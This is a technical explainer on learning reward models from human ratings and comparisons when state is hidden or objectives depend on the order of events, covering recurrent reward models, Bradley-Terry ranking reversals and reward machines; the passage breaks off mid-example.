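# Hidden State and Non-Markovian Objectives in Reward Learning from Labels

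## Reward models, labels and the Markov assumption

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment step by step and learns to collect more reward, a number it receives after each step. Research benchmarks usually define the reward with a formula. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) notes that elsewhere the formula is often missing or hard to write, since a task's designer may have only a description of what a good result looks like. In reward modelling, a common workaround, people label recordings of the agent, a second program (the reward model) learns from the labels to predict rewards, and the agent trains on the predictions.

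Most reward models rest on the assumption that the value of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of the values of its steps, each judged without regard to what came before. The assumption can fail because the learner's records leave out something the person giving the labels could see, or because that person cares about the order in which things happened.

### States, observations and recordings

The usual mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The Markov property is that the next state and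 the reward depend only on the current state and action, so knowing the earlier states as well would not help predict either. A trajectory is the sequence of states (or observations) and actions from one run of the agent, and a segment is a continuous part of a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and many authors discount later rewards in this sum by a constant factor per step.

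In an MDP the agent always knows the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, it may not. A POMDP adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation for the action taken and the state reached. Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate the difference with a row of four squares, one of them a goal and the other three identical in appearance. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. An agent that starts in one of the three identical squares, each equally likely, and moves east twice without observing the goal should assign probability 0.736 to being in the easternmost square. It computes that number from its record of moves and observations, because the square looks the same as the other two. A belief is a probability distribution over the states given this record. If computed correctly, it contains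 all the information in the record about the current state.

Learning from labels adds a third body of information, what the labeler sees, to the full state and the log. The full state is everything currently true of the environment that affects what can happen next. The log consists of the observations and actions that the learner records at each step and gives to the reward model. Any part of the full state that the log omits is hidden state. The labeler usually sees a video.

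The log can contain information that the video does not show. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues worked with simulated robots whose standard reward functions penalise large torques. The torques are the robot's actions, so the log includes them, but nobody can see them in a video clip. The team removed the penalty because human preferences could not have reflected it. Extra information in the log does limited harm to the fit, since a reward model can learn to give no weight to an input that never affects the labels. It is worse if the labeler reacts to something in the video that the log omits, because her labels then vary with a quantity that the reward model never receives.

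### Fitting a reward model to labels

Suppose that a person gives every trajectory a number. The reward model r predicts a reward for each step, the predictions are summed, and training adjusts r until the sums lie close to the ratings. The quantity to minimise is the squared error on summed rewards:

loss = sum over trajectories of (rating − [r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … ])²

Here o is the logged observation at a step and a is the action. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) trains its models this way. Multiple-instance learning is learning from labels attached to whole bags of items when the individual items have no labels. A rated trajectory is such a bag, where the steps are the items and their unseen rewards are the missing labels.

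Comparisons are the more common kind of label. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, so their labelers watched two clips of one to two seconds and chose the better one, or declared a tie, or clicked "can't tell". To connect such choices with rewards they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from paired contests. Write G₁ and G₂ for the summed predicted rewards of the two segments. Then

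P(labeler prefers segment 1) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

The predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first segment depends only on the difference G₁ − G₂. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative sum, over all comparisons, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. A tie counts half for each segment. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the labeler answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95.

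If the segments have equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward raises G₁ and G₂ by the same amount and leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. Ratings therefore determine that constant, while comparisons do not. In practice, using this extra information can make results worse. When Christiano and colleagues had a program supply exact segment totals and fitted them by squared error, the results on simulated robots were much worse than with comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari video games, neither method was consistently better.

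Papers on robot control and offline learning still start from this formula. *PrefMoE* (2026) and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), for example, both put a sum of per-step rewards inside the exponentials. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also treats the Bradley-Terry model as the canonical basis for reward models for language models, but there the score applies to a whole completion, with no sum over steps.

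### Why the standard model scores each step alone

Either loss allows any inputs to r. The standard choice is a single step's observation and action, mainly because algorithms for MDPs use a reward of the form R(s, a), and a reward model with the same inputs can take its place without further changes. Labels are also scarce. Christiano and colleagues had 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and a function of one step is far easier to learn from so few labels than a function of the whole history. They noted in a footnote that under partial observability the reward could depend on the entire sequence of observations, with a recurrent network to model it. Their Atari model took the last four observations as input.

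The labeling instructions also favoured the Markov assumption. Contractors on the Atari games were told to judge only what they saw in the clip and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. A labeler who follows these instructions has less than two seconds of history to react to. A per-step model's good fit to such labels is therefore weak evidence about what people care about when they watch an entire episode.

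A sum of per-step rewards can reproduce some rankings that seem to require judging a clip as a whole. In Reacher, one of the robot tasks, an arm should keep its tip near a target. The instructions rank an arm that stays at a middling distance above one that is near for a while and then far for a while. The sum gives the same ranking if the reward at each step is minus the squared distance. An arm that stays at distance 1 then averages −1 per step, while an arm that spends half its time at distance 0 and half at distance 2 averages −2.

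The function r cannot reward one event on condition that another came earlier unless its inputs record the earlier event. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards, because people frequently want to reward behaviour and not just states. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. They call this reward non-Markovian "if the state only records current requests and deliveries". The same reward becomes Markovian if the state also records outstanding requests.

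Whether a reward counts as Markovian depends on what the state contains, and papers define the state differently. Early and colleagues, for instance, call the logged variables "the state" and call a reward non-Markovian if it depends on anything more. A stricter usage defines the terms relative to the full state. An objective is then Markovian if it equals a sum of per-step rewards, each depending only on the current full state and action, and non-Markovian if it depends on earlier events even when the current full state is known. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) makes a related distinction between failures of the Markov property in the reward function, in the transition function, and in both.

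Under the stricter usage, a per-step model can fail even when the objective is Markovian. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, describe how two histories can end in the same observation but support different beliefs about the hidden state, and therefore different expected rewards. A model that receives only the observation has to give both histories the same score.

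### Carrying a memory forward

Recurrent reward models address the misfit by passing a memory vector, a short list of numbers, from each step to the next. The memory m starts every episode at the same value. At each step the network computes

new memory m′ = f(m, o, a), and then reward = g(o, a, m′)

and the rewards add up to a predicted return as before. Training adjusts f and g together to reduce the same losses, so the memory comes to hold whatever about the earlier steps helps to predict the labels. Nobody specifies in advance what that should be. The standard model is the special case in which g does not depend on m′.

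Early and colleagues built f from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its memory keeps and overwrites. They limited the memory to two numbers, which they knew was enough for their tasks. One of their designs predicts the return directly from the final memory, so the step rewards have to be calculated afterwards by subtracting the return predicted at each step from that predicted at the next. Their other designs output a reward at every step and add these up during training, and they recovered the individual rewards far more accurately.

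### The key and the treasure

One of those tasks, called Key, is a simple example of the problem. A robot moves for 100 steps about a square with a key zone near the bottom and a treasure zone near the top. The simulator switches a flag from 0 to 1 when the robot first enters the key zone, and the flag then stays at 1. Each step inside the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the flag is 1, and 0 otherwise. The reward model receives the robot's position and its moves, but not the flag. In a variant that is easier to calculate with, reaching the treasure gives a single reward of 10 if the robot went to the key zone first, and 0 otherwise.

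Suppose there are four kinds of episode, equally frequent and equally long, in which the robot visits neither zone, only the key zone, only the treasure, or the key zone and then the treasure. The ratings are 0, 0, 0 and 10. Suppose also that each visit takes one logged step and the rest of the path carries no information. A per-step model can assign one value to the key zone, another to the treasure zone and a baseline to everything else. The least-squares solution is 5 for each zone and a baseline of −2.5 per episode, which gives predictions of −2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. Each prediction is off by 2.5, so the mean squared error is 6.25. If the robot visits the treasure before the key zone, the same model predicts 7.5 for an episode that the labeler rates 0. A recurrent model can achieve an error of 0 by storing only whether the robot has entered the key zone.

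In the original task, where a program generated the ratings, Early and colleagues measured a mean squared error on returns of 7.76 for the step-by-step model and between 0.36 and 0.49 for their three recurrent models. History clearly helps here, but the reason depends on what the labeler was rewarding, and the ratings are compatible with at least two answers.

On reading A, she rewards the robot for holding the key. The video shows the key in the robot's gripper, but the log omits it. Her objective is Markovian, because the reward depends only on where the robot is and what it is holding when it arrives. The reward model needs the history only because the log has no column for what the robot is holding. If that column were added, a per-step model would be enough.

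On reading B, she rewards the robot for having visited the key zone before the treasure, regardless of what is in its gripper. The full state on arrival reveals that visit only if some trace of it remains, such as a key. If a robot went to the zone but failed to pick up the key, its full state at the treasure can be identical to that of a robot that never went, yet she would still rate the two differently.

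If every pickup succeeds and the robot never drops the key, holding the key and having visited the zone coincide in every episode. The two readings then produce the same labels, and a recurrent model trained on those labels learns the same memory and rewards under either reading. Early and colleagues, whose formalism covers both hidden facts about the environment and changes in the labeler's own mind, regard the choice between such framings as a matter of taste. Do readings A and B nevertheless call for different reward models? If so, what would a designer have to record or try out to learn which reading is true?

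## When the labeler reacts to state that the log leaves out

On reading A, the labeler pays for a fact about the robot that the video shows and the log omits. Her objective is Markovian. With s for the full state, her rating of an episode is

G = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …

The reward model has to predict G from the logged observations and the actions. We assume for now that the labeler sees the full state and rates without error, although real labelers often miss part of the state.

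### What a model with memory learns from ratings

Let L be the complete log of an episode, and give the model enough memory to compute any function f of it. With unlimited data, the average squared error splits into two terms:

E[(G − f(L))²] = E[Var(G | L)] + E[(E[G | L] − f(L))²]

Training affects only the second term, which reaches 0 when f(L) equals E[G | L], the mean rating of all episodes that share the log L. The first term is the spread of ratings among episodes with identical logs. The error can't fall below this term, because f must give those episodes the same prediction even if the labeler rated them differently.

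Suppose the gripper closes on the key in only 80 per cent of visits to the key zone, and the log records the visit but not the outcome. When the robot visits the key zone and then the treasure, the labeler rates the episode 10 if the pickup succeeded and 0 if it failed. The prediction that minimizes mean squared error is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Its squared error is 4 after a successful pickup and 64 after a failed one, which averages to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16. Predicting 10, the most common rating, would give an average of 20.

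The spread in these ratings is not label noise. Shown the same video again, the labeler would give the same number again.

For the four equally frequent kinds of episode in the earlier calculation, the best per-step model now gives 4 to each zone, with a baseline of −2, and has a mean squared error of 8. A recurrent model lowers the error to 4, the average of an irreducible 16 on a quarter of the episodes and 0 on the rest. A per-step model that also receives the state of the gripper has an error of 0. Memory fully replaced the missing sensor when every pickup succeeded, but here it removes only half of the error.

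The prediction of 8 is an expected reward under a belief. After one visit to the key zone, the belief gives probability 0.8 to holding the key, and the reward for entering the treasure zone is an average over that belief:

r(b, a) = sum over states s of b(s) × R(s, a)

If a robot goes to the key zone twice and the second attempt is as reliable as the first, the belief rises to 0.96, the expected reward rises to 9.6, and the floor for such episodes drops from 16 to 3.84. The size of the floor therefore depends on what the robot did as well as on what the log omits.

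A rating may not match the belief at a given step, because the belief uses the log only up to that step. The rating covers the whole episode, and later entries in the log may reveal what happened earlier. Suppose the log records a lamp that lights up just after the robot reaches the treasure if it arrived with the key. The expected reward on entering the treasure zone is still 8, but the best prediction of the total is 10 if the lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't. A recurrent model can get both totals right by assigning 8 at the treasure and then a correction of +2 or −8 once the log shows whether the lamp lit. The corrections average 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0, so they don't change which behaviour has the highest expected reward.

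The floor does not in itself harm the training of an agent that acts on the log alone. The agent cannot distinguish a full gripper from an empty one either, so 8 is the right value to use when comparing the trip with its alternatives. The floor matters more to someone who wants to know which episodes went wrong, because the model gives all of them the same score.

A longer memory can sometimes recover the hidden state, but it cannot in the simulated world of coloured blocks that Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2002) describe in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*. Their agent had to pick up a green block after clearing away anything on top of it, and it perceived little beyond the block it was focusing on. When it focused on a red block, it needed to know whether that block was sitting on the green one. It could work this out from its last observation and action if it had just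 looked up from the green block, but not if it had been looking at the table and then used an action that jumped to a red block.

Finney and colleagues discovered this while trying to build, by hand, the smallest decision tree over past observations and actions that would let the agent learn the optimal policy. They concluded that no amount of history could make the domain Markov, because some histories never identify the state. Their learning algorithm, which added distinctions about the past when these appeared to predict reward, had meanwhile grown its trees until they hit a size limit. (Redundant descriptions of the same state also fed this growth.)

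That control problem had no labels, but a reward model would run into the same ambiguity. After an uninformative history, the belief and the expected reward are still well defined, but the belief never becomes certain. Enlarging the memory cannot reduce the error to 0 because the log does not contain the missing information, and with few labels the larger model may fit coincidences in the data.

### Comparisons can reverse the ranking

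Comparisons don't record how much better one outcome is than another, and when some state is hidden, this can change which behaviour ranks higher. For example, suppose the robot can either take a coin worth 5 or open a chest that has a 0.4 probability of containing a prize worth 15 and is otherwise empty. The video shows the chest's contents, but the log records only that the robot opened it.

The chest is worth 6 on average, so a model fitted to ratings ranks it above the coin. A labeler who compares one recording of each prefers the chest only when it turned out to be full, so the chest loses 60 per cent of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model reproduces that percentage by scoring the chest about 0.41 below the coin, since ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41. An agent trained on these scores chooses the coin and earns 1 less per episode on average than it would by choosing the chest.

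Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general result that covers this example. They define hidden context as any information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden state is one kind. Others include the labeler's identity, when a dataset pools many people, and the criterion she applied. If p(a, b) is the probability, averaged over the hidden context, that the label favours option a over option b, then the Borda count of a, named after a voting rule, is the average of p(a, b) over all options b.

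Their theorem is that Bradley-Terry scores rank the options exactly by Borda count. It assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each option any score. The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. Leaving aside a small regularisation term, training stops when each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share:

sum over c of P(model predicts a beats c) = sum over c of p(a, c)

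A higher score means more predicted wins, so the option with more actual wins must have the higher score. Fitting ratings by least squares gives each option its expected utility instead, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also show.

An option's Borda count depends on which other options it is compared with. If the designer adds a statue that is always worth 10 to the choice between chest and coin, the chest beats the statue 40 per cent of the time and the coin never does. Averaged over its two rivals, the chest now wins 40 per cent of its comparisons and the coin 30 per cent, so Bradley-Terry ranks the chest above the coin. The ranking changed because the designer showed the labeler a different set of recordings, not because she changed her mind about the chest or the coin.

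The problem can also arise when no majority favours the worse option. In an example from the paper, option a is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, option b is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 1, and option c is always worth 2. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2, and most labels in every pair favour the option with the higher mean. But b beats c 90% of the time, which raises b's Borda count to 0.60, against 0.57 for a, and Bradley-Terry ranks b first.

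A better algorithm cannot solve this in general, because the comparisons may not contain enough information. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare an option that is always worth 0 with one that is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, and so has a mean of 1. If the second option's values are instead 1 and −3, its mean is −1. The labeler prefers it half the time in both cases, so no method that uses only her choices can determine whether its mean is above or below 0.

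The Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by mean if the hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to every option, and that distribution meets a mild further condition, as normal and uniform distributions do. Treating the variation this way is a reasonable approximation for random slips of judgement but a poor one for the kind of hidden state discussed here, which makes the chest vary a great deal and the coin not at all.

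A less reliable labeler can also restore the right order. Suppose she chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the values she saw in the two videos. With the values above, the chest still wins about 40 per cent of the time. If all the values are divided by 10, her choices become much noisier and the chest wins 0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.38, or about 52 per cent of the time. The formula is nearly linear for small differences, so the average of her choice probabilities follows the average of the values. The reversal happens because large differences in value make her choices nearly certain, and the labels then don't show how large those differences were.

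Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that output a distribution of scores for each option, and they use the width of the distributions to detect hidden context. Their measure r² is the share of the variation in scores that the model's inputs account for. They tested it on comparisons between chatbot answers, in which some labels favored the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the model's inputs did not include which criterion applied.

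At first, models trained on the mixture could identify the criterion from the user's prompt, since harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels. A recurrent model makes the same inference when it uses a visit to the key zone as evidence of a key. To remove this correlation, the team had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. One version of the method then had an r² of 0.53 on the mixed data, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone.

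A good detector should show this drop, but the drop does not identify the missing variable. Because the paper's definition of hidden context includes erratic judgement, a low r² does not establish that an outside fact is missing. Having the same person label a recording twice would help distinguish erratic judgement from a missing fact.

### What the person collecting the recordings could see

The prediction of 8 for the trip to the treasure also assumes that, given the history, each action in the recordings is independent of the hidden state. This holds in a standard POMDP because the agent chooses its actions from the history. Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, point out that it can fail when the data come from somebody with more information than the learner. One of their examples is a human driver who brakes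 for a pedestrian outside the view of the robot's camera.

Suppose a human operator drives the robot in the key example. She can see the gripper and drives on to the treasure only when it holds the key, so every recorded trip from the key zone to the treasure has a rating of 10. A reward model with memory learns to predict 10, and its error on these trips is 0. An agent that acts only on the logged state can't tell whether the gripper holds the key, so it drives on after every visit and earns 8 on average. If it is offered a safe alternative worth 9, it will still choose the trip, because the model predicts 10, and lose 1 on average.

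The model has averaged the reward over the wrong distribution. In the operator's data, her decision to drive on is itself evidence about the gripper. If b(s) is the belief from the history and π(a | h, s) is the probability that the collector takes action a after history h in state s, then

P(s | h, a) is proportional to b(s) × π(a | h, s)

If the collector cannot see the hidden state, π is the same for every s consistent with the history, so it cancels. Otherwise the learned reward depends on the collector's habits. An operator who keeps driving half the time when the gripper is empty produces a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.89 and a learned reward of 8.9. The environment and the labeler's objective are the same in all three cases.

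Gasse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a door, a light and two buttons. The light is red 60 per cent of the time and otherwise green. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person should press A, which works 60 per cent of the time. Suppose he watches someone who can see the light's colour and who presses A 90 per cent of the time when it is red, 40 per cent of the time when it is green, and B otherwise. The door opens after 77 per cent of her presses of A and 80 per cent of her presses of B. If he goes by those frequencies, he will press B, which works only 40 per cent of the time for him.

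Her presses are still useful to him because they limit what can be true. For a single decision, the probability that an action would bring about an outcome is at least the observed frequency of the action and the outcome together, and at most that frequency plus the frequency of all other actions. This gives a range of 0.54 to 0.84 for button A and 0.24 to 0.94 for button B. The same rule applies to the robot's operator, who drives on after 80 per cent of her visits to the key zone and always gets a 10, so the expected reward for an agent that always drives on must lie between 8 and 10. The true value is 8, but it can't be determined from her recordings.

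The simplest remedy would be to log what the collector saw. The learner could then estimate the result of each action separately in each hidden state and weight the results by how common the states are. This requires the collector to sometimes take every action in every state, but the operator never drives on with an empty gripper. Other episodes, such as those in which the robot goes straight to the treasure, would have to supply the missing case.

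Gasse and colleagues instead fit one model of the hidden dynamics to both the collector's episodes and the learner's own, and let only the rule for choosing actions differ between them. They tested this on the door and on a standard 50-step POMDP problem, with 512 episodes from a well-informed but imperfect collector. Their method needed fewer of the learner's own episodes than a method that discarded the collector's data or one that pooled everything as if the collector had no extra information. Both tests used toy problems, and the task was to predict observations rather than people's labels. But the paper treats the reward as part of the observation, so its argument also applies to a reward that depends on hidden state.

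The risk is greatest with human demonstrations, remote operation, and simulated teachers with access to the simulator's full state. Recordings of the learning agent's own behaviour, which Christiano and colleagues used, avoid the risk as long as the log includes everything the agent's policy receives.

### Estimating the belief before the reward

A recurrent reward model has to learn from the labels both how the hidden state behaves and how it affects the reward. Labels are expensive and unlabelled episodes usually are not, so it makes sense to learn the dynamics separately. Zolnouri and Cayci analyse this approach for environments with finitely many hidden states. The learner first estimates the transition and observation probabilities from unlabelled episodes using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring the hidden states and adjusting the probabilities to fit them.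 It then computes a belief at every step of each labelled recording. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. The learner therefore averages the features over the belief, adds them up along the recording, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate the weights from comparisons.

Their main theorem bounds the error in the estimated weights. In simplified form, without constants and logarithms, the bound is

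√d / (ρ√N) + T B ε / √ζ + M √ζ

The first term is sampling error, where d is the number of features and N is the number of comparisons. The factor ρ reflects how informative a comparison is when the choice is nearly certain, and it can shrink exponentially as recordings get longer. The middle term comes from errors in the learned dynamics, where T is the number of steps, B limits the size of the features, and ε is the average error in the belief per step. In the last term, M limits the size of the weights, and ζ is a constant that the proof adds to the covariance matrix of the features to make it invertible.

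More comparisons shrink only the sampling term. In the theorem, ζ is roughly proportional to ε, so the other two terms shrink with the square root of ε. Halving them therefore requires cutting the belief error to about a quarter. Once N is of the order of 1/ε, the belief error matters about as much as the shortage of labels, and money may be better spent on improving the dynamics model than on more labels.

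Errors in a belief can build up, since each update starts from the previous belief. To rule this out, Zolnouri and Cayci require the environment to mix, meaning that it gradually forgets its past. They measure the overlap between two probability distributions on a scale from 0, when no outcome is possible under both, to 1, when they are identical. Let κ₁ be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and κ₂ the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. The condition is

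α = (1 − κ₁)(4 − 3κ₂) < 1

If the condition holds, the expected belief error at any step is at most 1/(1 − α) times a quantity proportional to the error in the estimated dynamics. In an example environment with four states, the overlaps are 0.71 and 0.32, so α is 0.88 and the multiplier is about 8.

The key does not meet this condition. Away from the key zone, whether a robot has the key never changes, so a robot with the key and a robot without it can never reach the same next state. Then κ₁ is 0 and α is at least 1. The same holds for any hidden fact that some action is certain to leave unchanged, whether it is true or false. Such lasting facts are a main reason to give a reward model memory.

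According to the paper, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments. When the condition fails, the effect depends on what the model gets wrong about the dynamics. If the model puts the pickup rate at 75 per cent instead of 80, its belief stays off by 0.05 for the rest of the episode. If it wrongly includes a 1 per cent chance of dropping the key at each step, the error grows. After 50 steps, its belief has fallen from 0.8 to 0.48, and the expected reward from 8 to 4.8.

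Zolnouri and Cayci tested the stages of the procedure separately on synthetic problems. For the beliefs, they compared true and perturbed models with 20 states over 25 steps. The error rose and then levelled off, ending higher for larger α. It also grew roughly in proportion to the perturbation. For the dynamics, they used five environments with 25 states, chosen because numerical checks suggested the theorem's conditions held. With 80,000 episodes of 200 steps each, 20 iterations reduced the median error to 42 per cent of its starting value. A near-ideal version of the algorithm, with much less sampling error, reached 29 per cent.

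The reward experiment used between 10 and 50,000 comparisons and belief errors from 0.05 to 0.30, with 100 trials per setting. The error in the weights fell with more comparisons and was generally larger when the beliefs were worse, which agrees with the theorem. However, the experiment imposed belief errors of a chosen size on the features and drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula. It did not learn dynamics or compute beliefs from observations, and it is still unknown how the full procedure performs with people's labels.

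The assumption about labels matters most for reading A. In both the theorem and the experiment, the probability of a choice depends on the expected rewards under the correct beliefs, not on the hidden states that actually occurred. The chest and the coin have expected rewards of 6 and 5, so the formula gives the chest a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, but a labeler who sees inside the chest prefers it only 40 per cent of the time. The guarantee therefore applies to a labeler who knows no more about the hidden state than the log implies. If the labeler sees more, the ranking can still be reversed, even with perfect beliefs and unlimited comparisons.

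Correct beliefs do not fix the problem with the operator's recordings either. After a visit to the key zone, the belief in holding the key is 0.8, but every recorded trip has a rating of 10. Fitting the reward to those ratings gives 12.5 instead of 10 for arriving with the key, so the predicted value of the trip is still 0.8 × 12.5 = 10.

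## When the labeler's objective depends on the order of events

On reading B, the labeler rates an episode 10 if the robot's pickup failed and 0 if the robot never went to the key zone. Both robots can arrive at the treasure in the same full state, so no extra sensor would let a per-step model tell them apart.

### Same state, different past

An objective is non-Markovian if, given the full current state, the value of what comes next still depends on the past. A difference in ratings between two episodes is not enough to show this. Under a Markovian objective, two episodes can reach the same full state, continue identically and still end with different totals, because one had earned more reward before reaching that state.

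Let p and q be two routes of equal length that end in the same full state, and let c and d be two ways of continuing from there. Write G(p, c) for the labeler's rating of an episode that takes route p and then continuation c. If the rating is a sum of per-step rewards, whatever the robot earned along each route cancels, and

G(p, c) − G(p, d) = G(q, c) − G(q, d)

An objective is non-Markovian if this equation fails for any such routes and continuations. In the key example, p includes the failed pickup, q avoids the key zone, c goes to the treasure and d goes elsewhere. On reading B, the left side is 10 − 0 = 10 and the right side is 0 − 0 = 0, so the equation fails. On reading A, the gripper is empty throughout, so all four ratings are 0 and the equation holds.

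Comparisons don't measure the size of these differences, but they can reveal a violation. If the labeler prefers c to d after route p, but prefers d or has no preference after route q, no per-step reward on the full state can reproduce her choices.

### Has the past left a trace?

The definition depends on what the full state includes. In chess, a player may castle only if the king and the rook involved have never moved. The pieces on the board don't show whether they have moved, but that fact limits the legal moves, so it is part of the full state. An earlier event leaves a trace if the present full state would have been different without it.

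Suppose a laboratory requires visitors to sign a book before they enter. One visitor signs and then walks in. Another walks in first, then reaches back through the door and signs. If the book doesn't record the time, both end in the same full state, but the labeler rates the second visitor lower. Her objective is still Markovian, because it can be written as a penalty for entering while the book is unsigned. That penalty depends only on the current state and action, and signing later does not remove it.

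If a custom of calling out one's name at an unattended desk replaces the book, the sound dies away, and visitors reach the door in the same full state whether or not they called. A labeler who penalises only those who kept quiet for entering has a non-Markovian objective.

Suppose a labeler wants a robot never to touch a fragile vase. If the labeler deducts 10 points for every touch, a per-step penalty expresses the rule exactly, even when a touch leaves no trace. If the labeler instead deducts 10 points once, no matter how many touches there are, the penalty for a touch depends on whether the robot has touched the vase before. This objective is non-Markovian unless the first touch leaves a fingerprint or some other mark.

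A patrol robot has to visit rooms A, B, C and D in turn. In the corridor outside room C, its surroundings look the same whether it has just been to B or skipped it, so the value of entering C depends on the past. If the robot switches on a lamp in each room it visits, the lamps record its progress and a per-step reward is enough. (The robot may also remember its own route, but the usual formalism counts an agent's memory as part of the agent and not of the environment.)

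The hardest case is a game that a player wins by cheating, in a final position that honest play could also have produced. Suppose the labeler rates an honest win 10, an honest loss 0 and a cheated win 0. A per-step reward of +10 for winning and −10 for the illegal move matches all three ratings, and it gives a cheated loss −10. Her objective is Markovian if she agrees with that last number, but not if she rates every cheated game 0, because winning then adds 10 to the rating after honest play and nothing after cheating. A written record of the moves would be a trace of the cheating, and her objective would again be Markovian in the full state.

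People often leave out such details when they state a rule. For example, "Don't touch the vase" does not specify whether a second touch matters, which determines whether the objective is Markovian.

### Reward machines

A reward machine describes an objective of this kind with a small automaton that reads events and sets the reward. In the notation of Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, it consists of five parts:

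(U, u_I, AP, δ_u, δ_r)

U is a finite set of machine states, which the paper calls nodes, and every episode begins in node u_I. AP is the set of events the machine can read. A separate labelling function L assigns one of these events to each environment state. When the environment enters state s′ while the machine is in node u, the machine outputs the reward δ_r(u, L(s′)) and moves to node δ_u(u, L(s′)).

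Reading B needs two nodes, "not visited" and "visited", and three events.

| Current node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not visited | Key zone | Visited | 0 |
| Not visited | Treasure | Not visited | 0 |
| Not visited | Anything else | Not visited | 0 |
| Visited | Key zone | Visited | 0 |
| Visited | Treasure | Visited | 10 |
| Visited | Anything else | Visited | 0 |

This machine outputs the reward again each time the robot re-enters the treasure zone. If the labeler gives the reward only once per episode, the machine needs a third node to record that the reward has been given, and it outputs no reward after reaching that node.

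Shehab and colleagues use the patrol task as their running example. Their robot moves around a four-by-four grid whose cells each belong to one of the four rooms. If it passes through three cells of room A, one of B and one of C, the machine reads A, A, A, B, C. The first A moves the machine from u₀ to u₁, the next two leave it there, and B and C then move it to u₂ and u₃. The nodes represent how far the patrol has progressed, but not how long the robot stayed in each room.

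Shehab and colleagues infer the machine from an optimal agent's behaviour, without access to its rewards. If the agent acts differently in the same environment state after two different sequences of events, the sequences must have led to different nodes. Their algorithm collects such pairs of sequences and searches for the smallest machine that sends the two sequences in each pair to different nodes. This is the same-state comparison again, using the agent's choices instead of a labeler's ratings.

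Bacchus and colleagues had earlier defined the reward as a function of the entire sequence of states so far. Listing a value for every sequence is impossible, so they assigned values to formulas in a logic whose operators refer to the past, such as "previously", "once" and "since". The reward at each step is the sum of the values of the formulas true at that step. Reading B is a single formula, worth 10, that is true when the robot is at the treasure and was once in the key zone.

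To write the formula, the designer must choose between objectives that sound alike. "Reward the robot for achieving G" can mean a reward at every step on which G holds, only at the first such step, or at every step after G has held once. Similarly, the designer can reward every delivery that follows a request or only the first one, and can require delivery within a fixed number of steps. The logic can also give faster deliveries a larger reward. If three formulas give rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ for delivery within one, two and three steps, a delivery in one step earns r₁ + r₂ + r₃, while a delivery in three steps earns only r₃.

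Some objectives need far more memory than others. Recording whether the robot has ever been in the key zone takes one bit. Rewarding an agent when P was true exactly n steps ago requires a record of P over the last n steps, and Bacchus and colleagues point out that this can mean 2ⁿ distinct histories, or 1,024 for n = 10. No finite-state machine can handle a rule that needs an unlimited count, such as whether the robot has visited room A more often than room B in an episode of any length.

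### What per-step rewards cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a per-step reward can express when the environment and its states are given in advance. It considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each, it shows that there are tasks no per-step reward can express. The ranking of trajectories is closest to what labelers provide.

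Their example has two states, s₀ and then s₁, with two actions available in each. The good trajectories use each action exactly once, and the bad ones use the same action twice. One can picture a robot that passes two stops and should ring its bell at exactly one of them. Let a₁ be ringing and a₂ be staying silent, and let γ be the discount factor. The returns are

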